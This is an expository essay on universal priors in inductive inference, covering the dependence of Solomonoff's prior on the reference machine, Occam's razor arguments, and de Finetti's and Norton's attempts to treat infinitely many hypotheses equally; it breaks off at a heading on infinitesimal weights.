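# Universal priors and the choice of reference machine

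## What is a universal prior, and what is a reference machine?

A universal prior assigns a positive probability, before any data arrive, to every hypothesis a computer could work with. It belongs to inductive inference, the branch of statistics and philosophy that studies how to predict later observations from past ones. The usual construction treats hypotheses as computer programs and gives a program of $n$ bits the prior probability $2^{-n}$, so shorter programs start out more probable. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, and the machine a theorist chooses for measuring length is called the reference machine.

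Most Bayesian work starts with a prior suited to the domain and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with data into degrees of belief (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*). *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes as the Bayesian establishment view the position that rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and a fixed way of updating them, but doesn't constrain the prior, which expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. The universal prior is the best-known attempt to do better than leaving the choice of prior open. Rathmanner and Hutter even suggest that it solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference.

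The idea dates from the 1960s. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce them. He conceded that he had few rigorous results and discussed how much his method depended on the exact machine. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Andrei Kolmogorov said he had reached similar conclusions independently in 1963–1964. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin then supplied the rigorous framework, published in a survey by Zvonkin and Levin (1970), *The Complexity of Finite Objects*.

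### Predicting the next bit

In the standard setting, a predictor sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time. After each finite string $x$, it states a probability that the next bit is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that other inductive problems, such as predicting tomorrow's weather, predicting the colour of the next raven or classifying an image, reduce to this one once someone encodes the observations as bits.

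A hypothesis, here, is a rule $\mu$ that gives every finite string $x$ a number $\mu(x)$, the probability that the sequence begins with $x$. If $\mu$ is an ordinary probability measure, the empty string gets probability 1, and $\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x)$, because a sequence that begins with $x$ must go on with a 0 or a 1. A predictor who does not know which hypothesis is true gives hypothesis number $i$ a prior probability, or weight, $w_i$ and takes the weighted average, known as a mixture:

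$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x).$$

The probability that a 1 follows $x$ is then $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. This ratio already includes the update by Bayes' rule. After $x$, the weight of hypothesis $i$ becomes $w_i\,\mu_i(x)/\xi(x)$, so hypotheses that gave the data a high probability gain weight and the others lose it.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "every bit is 1" with weight 0.1 and "the bits are tosses of a fair coin" with weight 0.9. Five 1s in a row have probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/32 under the second, so their probability under the mixture is $0.1+0.9/32\approx 0.128$. After these five bits, the first hypothesis's weight rises to about 0.78, and the predicted probability of another 1 is 0.89. Bayes' rule does not determine the starting weights, and exchanging them would raise that prediction to about 0.998.

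### Why the computable hypotheses form a list

A universal prior needs a weight for each of infinitely many hypotheses, too many to write down one by one, so it helps if the hypotheses come in a list.

A hypothesis is computable if some Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited memory) can calculate $\mu(x)$ for every $x$ to any desired accuracy. A finite table of instructions completely specifies each Turing machine, and the table can be written as a finite string of bits. Finite strings can be listed, with shorter ones first. In Zvonkin and Levin's numbering, the empty string is 0, the string "0" is 1, "1" is 2, "00" is 3, and so on. So there are no more computable hypotheses than whole numbers, which means they are countable. The same hypothesis appears many times in the list, because different programs can calculate the same probabilities.

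Without the restriction to computable rules, no such list exists. Even the biased coins are too many to list, because there is one for every real number between 0 and 1. With the restriction, the list includes only the coins whose bias some program can calculate.

### From machines to hypotheses

The definitions below use monotone machines, which are a kind of Turing machine. A monotone machine reads its input bits in order from one tape, writes its output bits in order on another, and uses a third for scratch work. It never changes or erases an output bit. If the input $s$ produces the output $y$, then any longer input that begins with $s$ produces $y$ or an output that begins with $y$.

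Now suppose the input is a sequence of fair coin tosses. The machine is deterministic, but its output is now random, and the chance that the output begins with $x$ is a probability for $x$. So every monotone machine defines a hypothesis. A machine that copies its input defines the fair coin. One that ignores its input and writes 1s forever defines the hypothesis "every bit is 1". One that reads its input in pairs, and writes a 1 for the pair 11 and a 0 for any other pair, defines a coin that shows 1 a quarter of the time.

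Some machines can stop writing, such as one that copies its first input bit, then keeps copying if that bit was a 1 and writes nothing more if it was a 0. This machine gives the string "0" probability 1/2 but gives "00" and "01" probability zero, so half of the total probability is lost. An assignment that may lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. It satisfies $\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)\le\nu(x)$ and gives the empty string at most 1. Theorists accept semimeasures because no computation can list all the computable measures and nothing else, since from any such list one could compute another measure that it omits. A computation can, however, list all the monotone machines, including those that stop writing, and therefore all the semimeasures they produce.

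These semimeasures are lower semicomputable, which means that a computation can approximate them from below without ever showing how close the approximation is. To estimate the probability of $x$, the computation runs the machine on all finite inputs in parallel. Whenever an input of length $n$ produces an output that begins with $x$, it adds $2^{-n}$ to the estimate and ignores all extensions of that input from then on. The estimate can only rise, and it converges to the correct value, but at no stage can anyone rule out that some input still running will add to it. Conversely, every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine, apart from a technicality about the empty string, as *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) sets out.

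The meaning of the missing probability is less clear. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, an essay for newcomers, likens it to the possibility that the universe ends. Sterkenburg is unconvinced, because the sequence itself could encode such an ending. He regards semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity, which seems the safer reading.

### Universal machines and program length

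A universal machine can do the work of all the others. Take a list $T_1, T_2, T_3,\dots$ of all monotone machines, and give each number $i$ a code word $I(i)$, a finite string of bits. The universal machine $U$ first reads a code word and from then on behaves as the machine with that number:

$$U(I(i)\,p)=T_i(p)\quad\text{for every input } p.$$

$U$ must be able to detect where the code word ends and the input for $T_i$ begins, so the code must be prefix-free, meaning that no code word is the beginning of another. The simplest example gives machine 1 the code word 0, machine 2 the code word 10, machine 3 the code word 110, and so on, so the first zero marks the end. More compact codes exist, but every prefix-free code satisfies Kraft's inequality, $\sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))} \le 1$, where $\ell$ is length in bits. Giving some machines shorter code words therefore eventually requires giving others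 longer ones.

Wood and colleagues remark that the literature often defines a universal machine vaguely, as one that can emulate any other. Their own definition, given above, requires a list of all the monotone machines and a computable prefix-free code, but leaves the choice of both open. There are infinitely many universal machines, much as there are many programming languages in which one can write any program.

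Once a theorist has fixed $U$ as the reference machine, every finite string has a Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K_U(x)=\min\{\ell(p): U(p)=x\}.$$

Strictly, $K$ uses a version of $U$ that halts once it has written $x$. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a 1984 workshop talk, Solomonoff (2013) contrasts a million 1s, which have a very short program, with a random sequence, which has no description shorter than itself. He adds that nobody can know a sequence is random, because more searching might reveal a regularity. Complexity is in this sense incomputable, though a longer search can improve an upper estimate of it.

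The subscript $U$ denotes the reference machine, the machine relative to which complexity is measured. Zvonkin and Levin define complexity relative to an arbitrary method of decoding, and they warn that it depends very strongly on the method. For example, a decoder with the text of a particular novel built into it can recover that novel from a single bit. The choice matters less among universal machines, because the complexities of a string on any two of them differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. However, the definition does not limit the size of that constant.

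### Two definitions of the universal prior

The first definition is Solomonoff's, and it is almost mechanical: put coin tosses on the input tape of $U$ and find the chance that the output begins with $x$. A given program of length $\ell(p)$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so

$$M_U(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$. The sum runs over minimal programs only. If 0110 already makes $U$ write $x$, then so do 01100 and 01101, and to include those as well would count the same tosses twice.

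In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, Hutter (2005) connects this formula to two old maxims. Every program that fits the data contributes to the sum, in the spirit of Epicurus's advice to keep all explanations consistent with what one has seen. Shorter programs contribute exponentially more, in the spirit of Occam's razor. Because short programs dominate, $M_U(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K_U(x)}$. Sterkenburg points out that the two do not agree to within a constant, even for the variant of complexity designed for monotone machines.

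The second definition goes back to Levin and makes no mention of coins. Take a list $\nu_1,\nu_2,\nu_3,\dots$ of all lower semicomputable semimeasures and form a mixture, as with the two hypotheses above:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x),\qquad w_i>0,\quad \sum_i w_i\le 1.$$

The weights themselves must be lower semicomputable, and $\xi$ then is too. Any mixture of this kind is a universal mixture.

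Under either definition, the prior dominates every hypothesis on the list, meaning that it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. For the mixture, this holds because no term of the sum is negative, so dropping all but one leaves $\xi(x)\ge w_i\,\nu_i(x)$. The proofs that universal priors learn to predict well rely on this bound holding for the true hypothesis, whichever one on the list it is. Wood and colleagues proved that the two definitions give exactly the same class of priors. Both definitions allow $M_U(x0)+M_U(x1)$ to be less than $M_U(x)$, so Solomonoff divides by the sum and computes the chance of a 1 as $M_U(x1)/(M_U(x0)+M_U(x1))$. Other writers divide by $M_U(x)$ and accept that the chances of a 0 and a 1 add up to less than 1.

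### The assumption that the world is computable

A universal prior covers every computable hypothesis, but treating these as the only hypotheses worth considering is an assumption about the world. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* openly starts from what it calls the minimal assumption that our world is computed. Sterkenburg considers this an inductive assumption like any other, and a hard one to evaluate, because it implies that we only ever meet sequences that a computation could have generated. He quotes the statistician Schervish, who saw no sign that nature is "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The assumption also fits poorly with ordinary statistical practice. Solomonoff observes that statistical models usually have parameters with infinitely many bits, and that his error bound, which depends on a hypothesis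 having a finite description, needs modification before it applies to them.

One reply makes a claim about predictors rather than about nature. People can only use prediction methods that a computer could carry out, so they could ask for nothing better than a method that does about as well as every computable predictor. A universal prior does this in a precise sense, but no computable method can, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence in which every bit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. Because that sequence is computable, some other computable predictor gets it right. The universal prior is therefore not a method that people can use, and the reply justifies it at most as an ideal.

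However, the assumption makes it easier to choose the weights. It reduces the hypotheses to a countable list, and a prior cannot give every hypothesis a positive weight if there are uncountably many. Choosing the weights is still difficult, and more hypotheses would make it harder.

### What the definition leaves open

The definition of the mixture requires only that the weights $w_1, w_2, w_3,\dots$ be positive, lower semicomputable and at most 1 in total, which leaves their exact values open. In the coin-tossing version, the choice of code words fixes the weights, because the tosses begin with $I(i)$ with probability $2^{-\ell(I(i))}$, and this probability is the weight of machine number $i$ in the list.

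Solomonoff acknowledged that the prior depends on the machine, but he expected a large body of data to make the choice relatively unimportant. Sterkenburg reports that many still see the choice as a main challenge for the theory. The exact question is whether anything singles out one assignment of weights to the list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, or equivalently one universal machine $U$, as the right one. If nothing does, the question becomes how much the prior's predictions depend on the choice.

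## Must every prior over infinitely many hypotheses favour some of them?

A prior cannot give equal weight to every hypothesis in an infinite list, although equal weights would seem the fairest choice. Suppose every hypothesis gets the same weight $c$. If $c$ is positive, the weights of enough hypotheses add up to more than 1. For example, if $c$ is one in a billion, the first billion and one hypotheses exceed that total. If $c$ is zero, the total is zero rather than 1 by countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities in a list add up to the probability that one of them holds.

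Unequal weights are also limited. If $k$ hypotheses each have a weight of at least $e$, where $e$ is any threshold above zero, their total weight is at least $ke$. The total can't exceed 1, so $k\le 1/e$. At most 100 hypotheses can have a weight of 1 per cent or more, and at most a million can have a weight of one in a million or more. The infinitely many others have weights below the threshold.

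Now suppose that every hypothesis has a positive weight, as a universal prior requires. Only finitely many hypotheses weigh as much as any given one, so we can sort the whole list from heaviest to lightest, and each hypothesis gets a definite place. Write the sorted weights as $w_1\ge w_2\ge w_3\ge\dots$. The first $n$ entries each weigh at least $w_n$, so $n\,w_n\le 1$, and therefore

$$w_n\le \frac{1}{n}.$$

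If hypotheses are listed from most to least probable, the thousandth has weight at most 1/1000 under any prior. No prior can give the $n$th hypothesis weight $1/n$ for every $n$, because the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit. A prior that splits its weight equally among the first thousand hypotheses and gives the rest zero favours those thousand as strongly as possible, since Bayes' rule never raises a weight of zero.

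The mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys met the problem well before anyone had defined a Turing machine. In *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability* (1919), they asked how probable it is that an unknown whole number is 1053, if all whole numbers are equally probable. Suppose the answer is some positive real number $\lambda$. Then there is a whole number $M$ so large that $1/M$ is less than $\lambda$. But $1/M$ is the probability of 1053 when there are only $M$ alternatives, and adding alternatives can't make 1053 more probable. So the answer is smaller than every positive real number. Wrinch and Jeffreys refused to call it zero, because then a possible value would have the same probability as an impossible one. They concluded that it must be an infinitesimal greater than zero, and that a complete theory of probability needs more than the real numbers.

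If probabilities are real-valued and countably additive, any prior over infinitely many hypotheses has to favour some of them. Infinitesimal probabilities, or a theory without countable additivity, might still allow some form of equal treatment.

### An order and a rate of decrease

Sorting the hypotheses by weight, largest first, separates a positive prior into an order of the hypotheses and a rate of decrease, given by the sequence of weights $w_1, w_2, w_3,\dots$. Any order can be combined with any sequence of positive numbers that never increases and adds up to at most 1. If several hypotheses tie, more than one order describes the same prior. The order exists even if no computation can find it, as can happen when the weights are only lower semicomputable.

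The rate determines how much it costs a predictor if the true hypothesis is far down the list. Sterkenburg measures this cost in log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened, summed over all observations and counted in bits. Taking logarithms of the dominance bound, $\xi(x)\ge w_n\,\mu_n(x)$, gives

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu_n(x)\;-\;\log_2 w_n.$$

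So on every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis $n$ by at most $-\log_2 w_n$ bits. Someone who gives probability 1/2 to each toss of a coin loses one bit per toss, so an excess of 100 bits is the gap after 100 tosses between that person and a predictor who foresaw every toss.

The code 0, 10, 110 and so on gives entry $n$ the weight $2^{-n}$, so entry 100 has a 100-bit code word and a weight of about 8 in $10^{31}$. Weights proportional to $1/n^2$ fall much more slowly. Multiplying $1/n^2$ by $6/\pi^2$ makes the weights add up to 1, and entry 100 then gets about 6 in 100,000, which corresponds to 14 bits. A code can achieve nearly the same rate. For example, 100 in binary is 1100100, and putting six zeros in front to show that seven digits follow gives a 13-bit code word.

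Still slower series exist, such as

$$w_n=\frac{1}{\log_2(n+1)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(n+2)}.$$

Here the subtracted part of each term cancels the first part of the next, so the sum is exactly 1. The table compares the code lengths in bits, and its second column gives the shortest length that the upper bound of $1/n$ allows at each position.

| Entry $n$ | Lowest possible cost | Logarithmic series above | Weights proportional to $1/n^2$ | Weights $2^{-n}$ |
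|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 16.1 | 20.6 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 40.6 | 1,000,000 |

In the last column, $n$ is a place in a list, so the formula is not a penalty on program length, although it looks the same. The universal prior halves the weight for each extra bit of a program. There are $2^\ell$ strings of $\ell$ bits, so a string of that length stands near place $2^\ell$ in a list ordered by length. If a prior treats all strings of equal length alike, each can get at most $2^{-\ell}$, because $2^\ell$ of them share the total. Halving the weight for each extra bit is therefore close to the slowest decrease possible. At entry 1,000,000, it gives a weight of something like $2^{-20}$ or $2^{-30}$.

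### No prior is the flattest

If equal weights are impossible, there is also no prior that comes closest to them, because any positive prior can be made flatter.

Let $R_n=w_n+w_{n+1}+w_{n+2}+\dots$ be the weight that remains from entry $n$ onwards. Divide each weight by the square root of this tail, and then by 2:

$$v_n=\frac{w_n}{2\sqrt{R_n}}.$$

The new weights still add up to at most 1. To see why, note that $w_n=R_n-R_{n+1}$, which factorises as

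$$w_n=\left(\sqrt{R_n}-\sqrt{R_{n+1}}\right)\left(\sqrt{R_n}+\sqrt{R_{n+1}}\right).$$

The second bracket is at most $2\sqrt{R_n}$, so $v_n\le\sqrt{R_n}-\sqrt{R_{n+1}}$. When we add these differences, everything cancels except $\sqrt{R_1}$, which is at most 1. The ratio of new weight to old is $1/(2\sqrt{R_n})$, which grows without limit because the tail shrinks to zero. Far enough down the list, the new prior gives every hypothesis at least a thousand times its old weight.

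With $w_n=2^{-n}$, the construction gives $v_n=2^{-(n+3)/2}$, and the code length of entry 100 ($-\log_2$ of its weight) falls from 100 bits to 51.5. A second round reduces it to about 28 bits. To make room for these gains, the first round lowers the weight of entry 1 from 1/2 to 1/4 and also lowers that of entry 2. Entry 3 is unchanged, and every later entry gains weight.

So a theorist who wants to be as even-handed as possible still has to choose how fast the weights decrease, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one rate to another. But if only lower semicomputable weights are allowed, there is a largest series, up to a constant factor.

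### Counting as a defence of Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Several writers have tried to derive it from counting alone, treating hypotheses as programs. For any threshold $e > 0$, only finitely many programs weigh $e$ or more. If the longest of these has $L$ bits, every program longer than $L$ bits weighs less than $e$. The only assumption about the prior is that its weights add up to at most 1, so it seems that everyone with coherent beliefs must eventually treat long programs as improbable.

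*A Proof of Occam's Razor*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion through averages. It assumes that each level of complexity contains only finitely many hypotheses, and takes the average prior probability at each level. These averages add up to no more than the hypotheses' total probability, so the series converges and the averages must tend to zero. *Against Occam's Razor* uses totals instead, noting that under any prior, the combined probability of all hypotheses above a given complexity tends to zero as that complexity increases. A more recent attempt at a proof, *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor* (2025), considers all models that can be expressed in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and notes that infinitely many of them explain any past observation.

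The argument does rule out a prior under which each program is more probable than every shorter one. Programs have a minimum length but no maximum, so a prior can favour shorter programs over longer ones at every length, but it can favour longer programs only up to some length.

The counting argument rules out very little else. For example, it allows a prior that makes every program of up to a million bits more probable than every shorter program. There are finitely many programs of up to a million bits, so we can rank them from longest to shortest, give them decreasing weights in that order, and divide the remaining probability among programs longer than that. A million bits is about 125,000 characters of text, enough to state many of the theories that scientists compare, so under this prior the longer of two such theories would be more probable.

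The conclusion also holds however the weights are shuffled. Suppose someone takes a prior that favours short programs and reassigns its weights at random, so that a program of a billion bits now has weight 1/2 and the shortest program has almost nothing. There are still only finitely many programs above any positive threshold, so one of them is the longest. $L$ may now be enormous, but the proof never limited its size. *Against Occam's Razor* acknowledges that its argument works for any way of numbering the hypotheses, so "complexity" in it can mean anything.

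The essay does point out that, under any reasonable definition of simplicity, only finitely many hypotheses are simpler than a given one, so every list ordered from simplest up must eventually reach complicated ones. Two people with different definitions will therefore agree that nearly all hypotheses far down either list are complicated. But a hypothesis in tenth place on one list can be in place $10^{100}$ on the other, and the argument doesn't establish which definition is right.

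This matters because scientists use the razor to choose between particular hypotheses. Suppose a marble rolls 1, 4, 9 and 16 centimetres in the first 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. The law $x=t^2$ fits, and so does

$$x=t^2+(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)(t-4).$$

At five seconds, the simpler law predicts 25 centimetres and the longer one predicts 49. Both laws fit the data perfectly, so the experiment hasn't changed the ratio of their probabilities. The counting argument doesn't constrain that ratio, so the longer law could have started out a thousand times more probable.

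Another defence of the razor relies on Solomonoff's proof that his prediction method, which favours simpler continuations of the data, is reliable. This might suggest that a preference for simplicity is reliable too, but Sterkenburg (2016) concluded that the argument does not justify the razor. The theorems in his later *Solomonoff Induction* show why. A mixture converges to the true probabilities, and satisfies the bound on log loss, whenever the true hypothesis is on the list with a positive weight. Putting complicated hypotheses first changes the size of the bound for each hypothesis but leaves the mixture reliable in the same sense, so the choice of order must rest on some further assumption.

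### Where an order might come from

Wrinch and Jeffreys published two papers called *On Certain Fundamental Principles of Scientific Inquiry*, in 1921 and 1923, according to MacTutor's *Harold Jeffreys on Logic and Scientific Inference*. They wanted to explain how experience can make a scientific law probable. If infinitely many laws share the probability equally, each starts with an infinitesimal probability, and no finite series of successful predictions will make any of them likely. Yet physicists do become nearly certain of some laws. Wrinch and Jeffreys therefore postulated that the admissible laws form a countable list, with simpler laws earlier in the list, and that their prior probabilities are the terms of a convergent series, like 1/2, 1/4, 1/8.

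To rank laws by simplicity, they wrote laws as differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rates of change, with whole numbers as coefficients. *The stages of scientific evolution according to Dorothy Wrinch* describes how they measured an equation's complexity by adding its order (how many times it differentiates the quantity), its degree (the power to which it raises the highest derivative) and the absolute values of its coefficients. Because these are all positive whole numbers, only finitely many equations share any given total, so all the equations can be listed in order of complexity, with some convention to settle ties. On this account, scientists choose the simpler law because it is more likely to be true, not because it is more convenient.

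Growth at a rate of 2 per second follows the equation $y'-2y=0$, where $y'$ is the rate of change of $y$. Its order and degree are both 1 and its coefficients have absolute values 1 and 2, so its complexity is $1+1+1+2=5$. If the rate is 2.000001 instead, whole-number coefficients require $1{,}000{,}000\,y'-2{,}000{,}001\,y=0$, which has a complexity of 3,000,003. The postulate therefore strongly favours round constants over others that no instrument could tell apart from them, which is far more than counting the hypotheses could justify.

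*The stages of scientific evolution according to Dorothy Wrinch* reports that the Simplicity Postulate neither spread fast nor lasted long. One weakness is that a law's complexity depends on the choice of units. In the same example, measuring time in minutes changes the rate from 2 per second to 120 per minute, which raises the law's complexity from 5 to 123. If every law is to have a positive probability, the probabilities must form a convergent series, but the order of the laws depends on how one writes them down.

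Requiring a prior to be computable further restricts the order in which it can rank hypotheses. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber (2000) assumed that the history of the universe comes from a probability distribution with a finite formal description. He proved that any such distribution must give low probability to universes without short descriptions.

The reason is easiest to see when a program of $c$ bits computes the prior. By the same counting argument, at most $2^k$ hypotheses can have a weight of $2^{-k}$ or more, so about $k$ more bits are enough to pick one of them out. Any such hypothesis therefore has a description of about $c+k$ bits, made up of the program and the hypothesis's position in a list of all hypotheses that heavy. A hypothesis with no description nearly that short must weigh less than $2^{-k}$.

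This restricts the shuffling. A prior that gives weight 1/2 to a hypothesis with no description shorter than a million bits must take about a million bits to describe. But the theorem doesn't require a prior to make hypotheses with short descriptions probable. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the assumption behind the theorem is "a major inductive bias". The number $c$, like the length of every other description here, also depends on the reference machine.

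## Can all hypotheses be treated equally by weakening the rules of probability?

If nothing distinguishes the hypotheses before the data arrive, then swapping any two should make no difference, so all of them should have the same weight. This is impossible on an infinite list if probabilities must be real-valued and countably additive. Several writers value the symmetry enough to give up one of these two requirements.

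The principle of maximum entropy doesn't single out a prior on an infinite list of hypotheses. The principle is to choose the prior with the largest entropy, $-\sum_i w_i\log_2 w_i$, which measures in bits how evenly a prior spreads its weight. On a list of $N$ hypotheses, equal weights achieve the maximum entropy of $\log_2 N$ bits. On an infinite list, equal weights on the first $N$ hypotheses still have an entropy of $\log_2 N$ bits, and $N$ can be as large as one likes, so there is no finite maximum. Some priors have infinite entropy, including the slow logarithmic series from the earlier table. But entropy depends only on the sizes of the weights, so every reshuffling of such a prior also has infinite entropy and satisfies the principle equally well.

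### De Finetti's lottery

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti kept the equal weights and dropped countable additivity. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (Regazzini, 2012) traces the idea from de Finetti's first paper on it through his correspondence with the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. De Finetti imagined a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number. Each ticket has probability zero, yet some ticket is certain to win. This is consistent if probabilities have to add up only over finitely many alternatives, a weaker rule called finite additivity.

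*Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha, 2004) quotes de Finetti's complaint that countable additivity forces people to assign "practically the entire probability to some finite set of events, perhaps chosen arbitrarily". With weights of $2^{-n}$, for example, the first ten hypotheses share 99.9 per cent of the probability. De Finetti thought a formal axiom should only keep beliefs consistent, and he found it strange that this one required in advance that probability be concentrated in this way. He was willing to use countable additivity where it was useful, but he refused to make it a rule for every case.

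Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, explains that de Finetti's lottery is open to a sure loss. A bookmaker who thinks zero is a fair price for a bet on any ticket will give away, for each ticket, a bet that pays \$1 if it wins, and must then pay \$1 whichever ticket wins. Bayesians call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many take openness to one as a sign of incoherent beliefs. De Finetti used Dutch books to justify the other axioms, but he replied that these arguments assume that a combination of fair bets is itself fair, which he accepted for a few small bets but not for infinitely many. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, thinks a standard argument against Dutch books with infinitely many bets is too quick, because it doesn't distinguish between different senses in which a series of random winnings can converge.

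Another objection is that no real procedure could pick a whole number without favouring the smaller ones. Bartha answers that for every mechanism that favours ticket $m$ over ticket $n$, there is another that favours $n$ over $m$, so a person who doesn't know the mechanism can still treat the tickets alike. He admits that this only shifts the dispute to how the mechanisms should be weighted.

### Conglomerability

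The more serious problem with de Finetti's proposal is that it gives up a property called conglomerability. A partition divides the possibilities into cells, exactly one of which contains the truth. A prior is conglomerable over a partition if, whenever a proposition's probability given each cell lies in some interval, its unconditional probability lies in that interval too. For example, someone who would be at least 50 per cent sure of rain whichever cell they learned was the true one should be at least 50 per cent sure now.

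Lecture notes from MIT illustrate the failure with the square numbers. They define the probability of a set of whole numbers as its density, the share of the numbers from 1 to $n$ that belong to the set, in the limit as $n$ grows. Only 1,000 of the first million numbers are squares, and the share keeps falling toward zero, so the squares have density zero. Each square can be paired with a non-square (1 with 2, 4 with 3, 9 with 5, 16 with 6, and so on) so that every whole number is in exactly one pair. Given any pair, the probability of a square is 1/2, although it is zero before the pair is known.

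The mathematician Lester Dubins sent de Finetti an example that looks even worse, because every possible observation favors the same hypothesis. Let A be the proposition that a number comes from de Finetti's lottery, and let B be the proposition that it comes from a lottery in which number $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$. Each has a prior probability of 1/2. Suppose the number turns out to be 7, which had probability zero under A and 1/128 under B. Bayes' rule then gives A probability zero and B probability 1. Any other number would have had the same effect, so someone undecided between A and B knows before the draw that they will end up certain of B.

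If the numbers in Dubins's example stand for hypotheses, the example is about choosing a prior. Someone undecided between equal weights and weights that halve at each step would settle on the halving weights on learning which hypothesis was true, no matter which one it was.

De Finetti answered that such results are "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". Howson considers this answer disingenuous. He cites Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), who proved that, under quite general conditions, a prior that is finitely but not countably additive and takes infinitely many values fails to be conglomerable over some countable division. Countably additive priors are always conglomerable over countable divisions, but can fail to be over uncountable ones.

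### The order comes back

De Finetti's lottery gives each ticket, and each finite set of tickets, probability zero. It does not specify the probabilities of infinite sets, but predictions depend on them. Infinitely many computable hypotheses predict that the next bit will be 1, and infinitely many others predict 0, so the probability of a 1 is the probability of an infinite set of hypotheses.

Density is the obvious way to fill the gap, but density depends on the order of the list. In the usual order, half of all whole numbers are even. Now write the same numbers with two odd ones before each even one:

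$$1,\,3,\,2,\,5,\,7,\,4,\,9,\,11,\,6,\dots$$

Every whole number still appears exactly once, but the even numbers now have density 1/3. The density depends on the order of the list, just as the sum of a conditionally convergent series depends on the order of its terms. In *Infinite Lottery Machines*, the philosopher John Norton quotes the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who held that the probability of an even integer can be any number between 0 and 1, depending on how one takes the limit. Jaynes concluded that an infinite set has no definite properties in probability theory until someone specifies the limiting process that produces it. Norton objects that this would exclude real cases, such as eternal inflation, where cosmologists have to reason about infinitely many "pocket universes" that come in no preferred order.

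Density also leaves the probability of some sets undefined. The numbers whose first digit is 1 make up 56 per cent of the first 199 numbers, 11 per cent of the first 999 and 56 per cent of the first 1,999, and the share never converges. Equal weights and the order do not determine a probability for such sets, so a prior that covers them needs further choices.

For a predictor, the order can do everything that unequal weights do. Take as hypotheses all the computable infinite sequences of bits, each listed once, and pick any probability measure on sequences whatsoever. Some order of the list gives, for every finite string $x$, a density of sequences beginning with $x$ that equals the measure's probability of $x$. To construct it:

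- Start with an infinite series of sequences, computable or not, in which every beginning turns up with the right frequency.
- Replace the $n$th of them with a computable sequence that agrees with it on the first $n$ bits and isn't on the list yet. There are always infinitely many to choose from.
- Keep positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for computable sequences that would otherwise never appear. These positions take up a vanishing share of the list.

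One such order makes the predictor always assign probability 1/2 to each possible next bit, so it learns nothing from data. Another reproduces the predictions of the normalized version of Solomonoff's prior, in which the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 add up to 1. Every individual hypothesis has weight zero in both cases, so equal weights do not constrain what the predictor expects.

### Symmetry under every relabelling

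Rearranging finitely many entries on the list never changes a density, but rearranging infinitely many can. Norton thinks that a lottery which favours no outcome must be symmetrical under infinite rearrangements too. His condition, label independence, requires every truth about the chances to remain true however one permutes the labels on the outcomes. This amounts to the usual idea of fairness for a roulette wheel, but it contradicts even finite additivity for an infinite lottery.

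Norton's own example divides the whole numbers into four sets, but three are enough. Sort the numbers into

$$\{1,4,7,\dots\},\quad \{2,5,8,\dots\},\quad \{3,6,9,\dots\}.$$

A relabelling can exchange any two of these three sets, so each has the same chance $c$. The union of the first two is infinite, and so is its complement, so some relabelling turns the union into $\{1,4,7,\dots\}$. The union must therefore also have chance $c$. By finite additivity its chance is $2c$, so $c=0$. But the three sets together include every number, so $3c=1$. Pruss (2020), in *Label independence and lotteries*, observes that classical probability runs into a contradiction if even one infinite set with an infinite complement has a definite probability.

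Norton gives up additivity, and so no longer treats these chances as probabilities. He argues that anyone who insists on a probability measure has changed the problem by adding a preferred numbering. Other writers, including Bartha, think finite additivity is too important to give up, so they accept less symmetry.

Norton instead proposes a logic in which two sets have the same chance whenever a relabelling can turn one into the other. This logic needs no order, but it is of almost no use to a predictor. "The next bit is 1" and "the next hundred bits are all 1" each hold under infinitely many hypotheses and fail under infinitely many, so they have the same chance. Norton accepts a similar result for theories of many universes and, according to *Comparative infinite lottery logic* (2020), thinks we should despair of evaluating them by such chances. That paper attributes his negative results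 to his treating chance as a quantity in its own right, and proposes using only comparisons of likelihood.

### Infinitesimal weights

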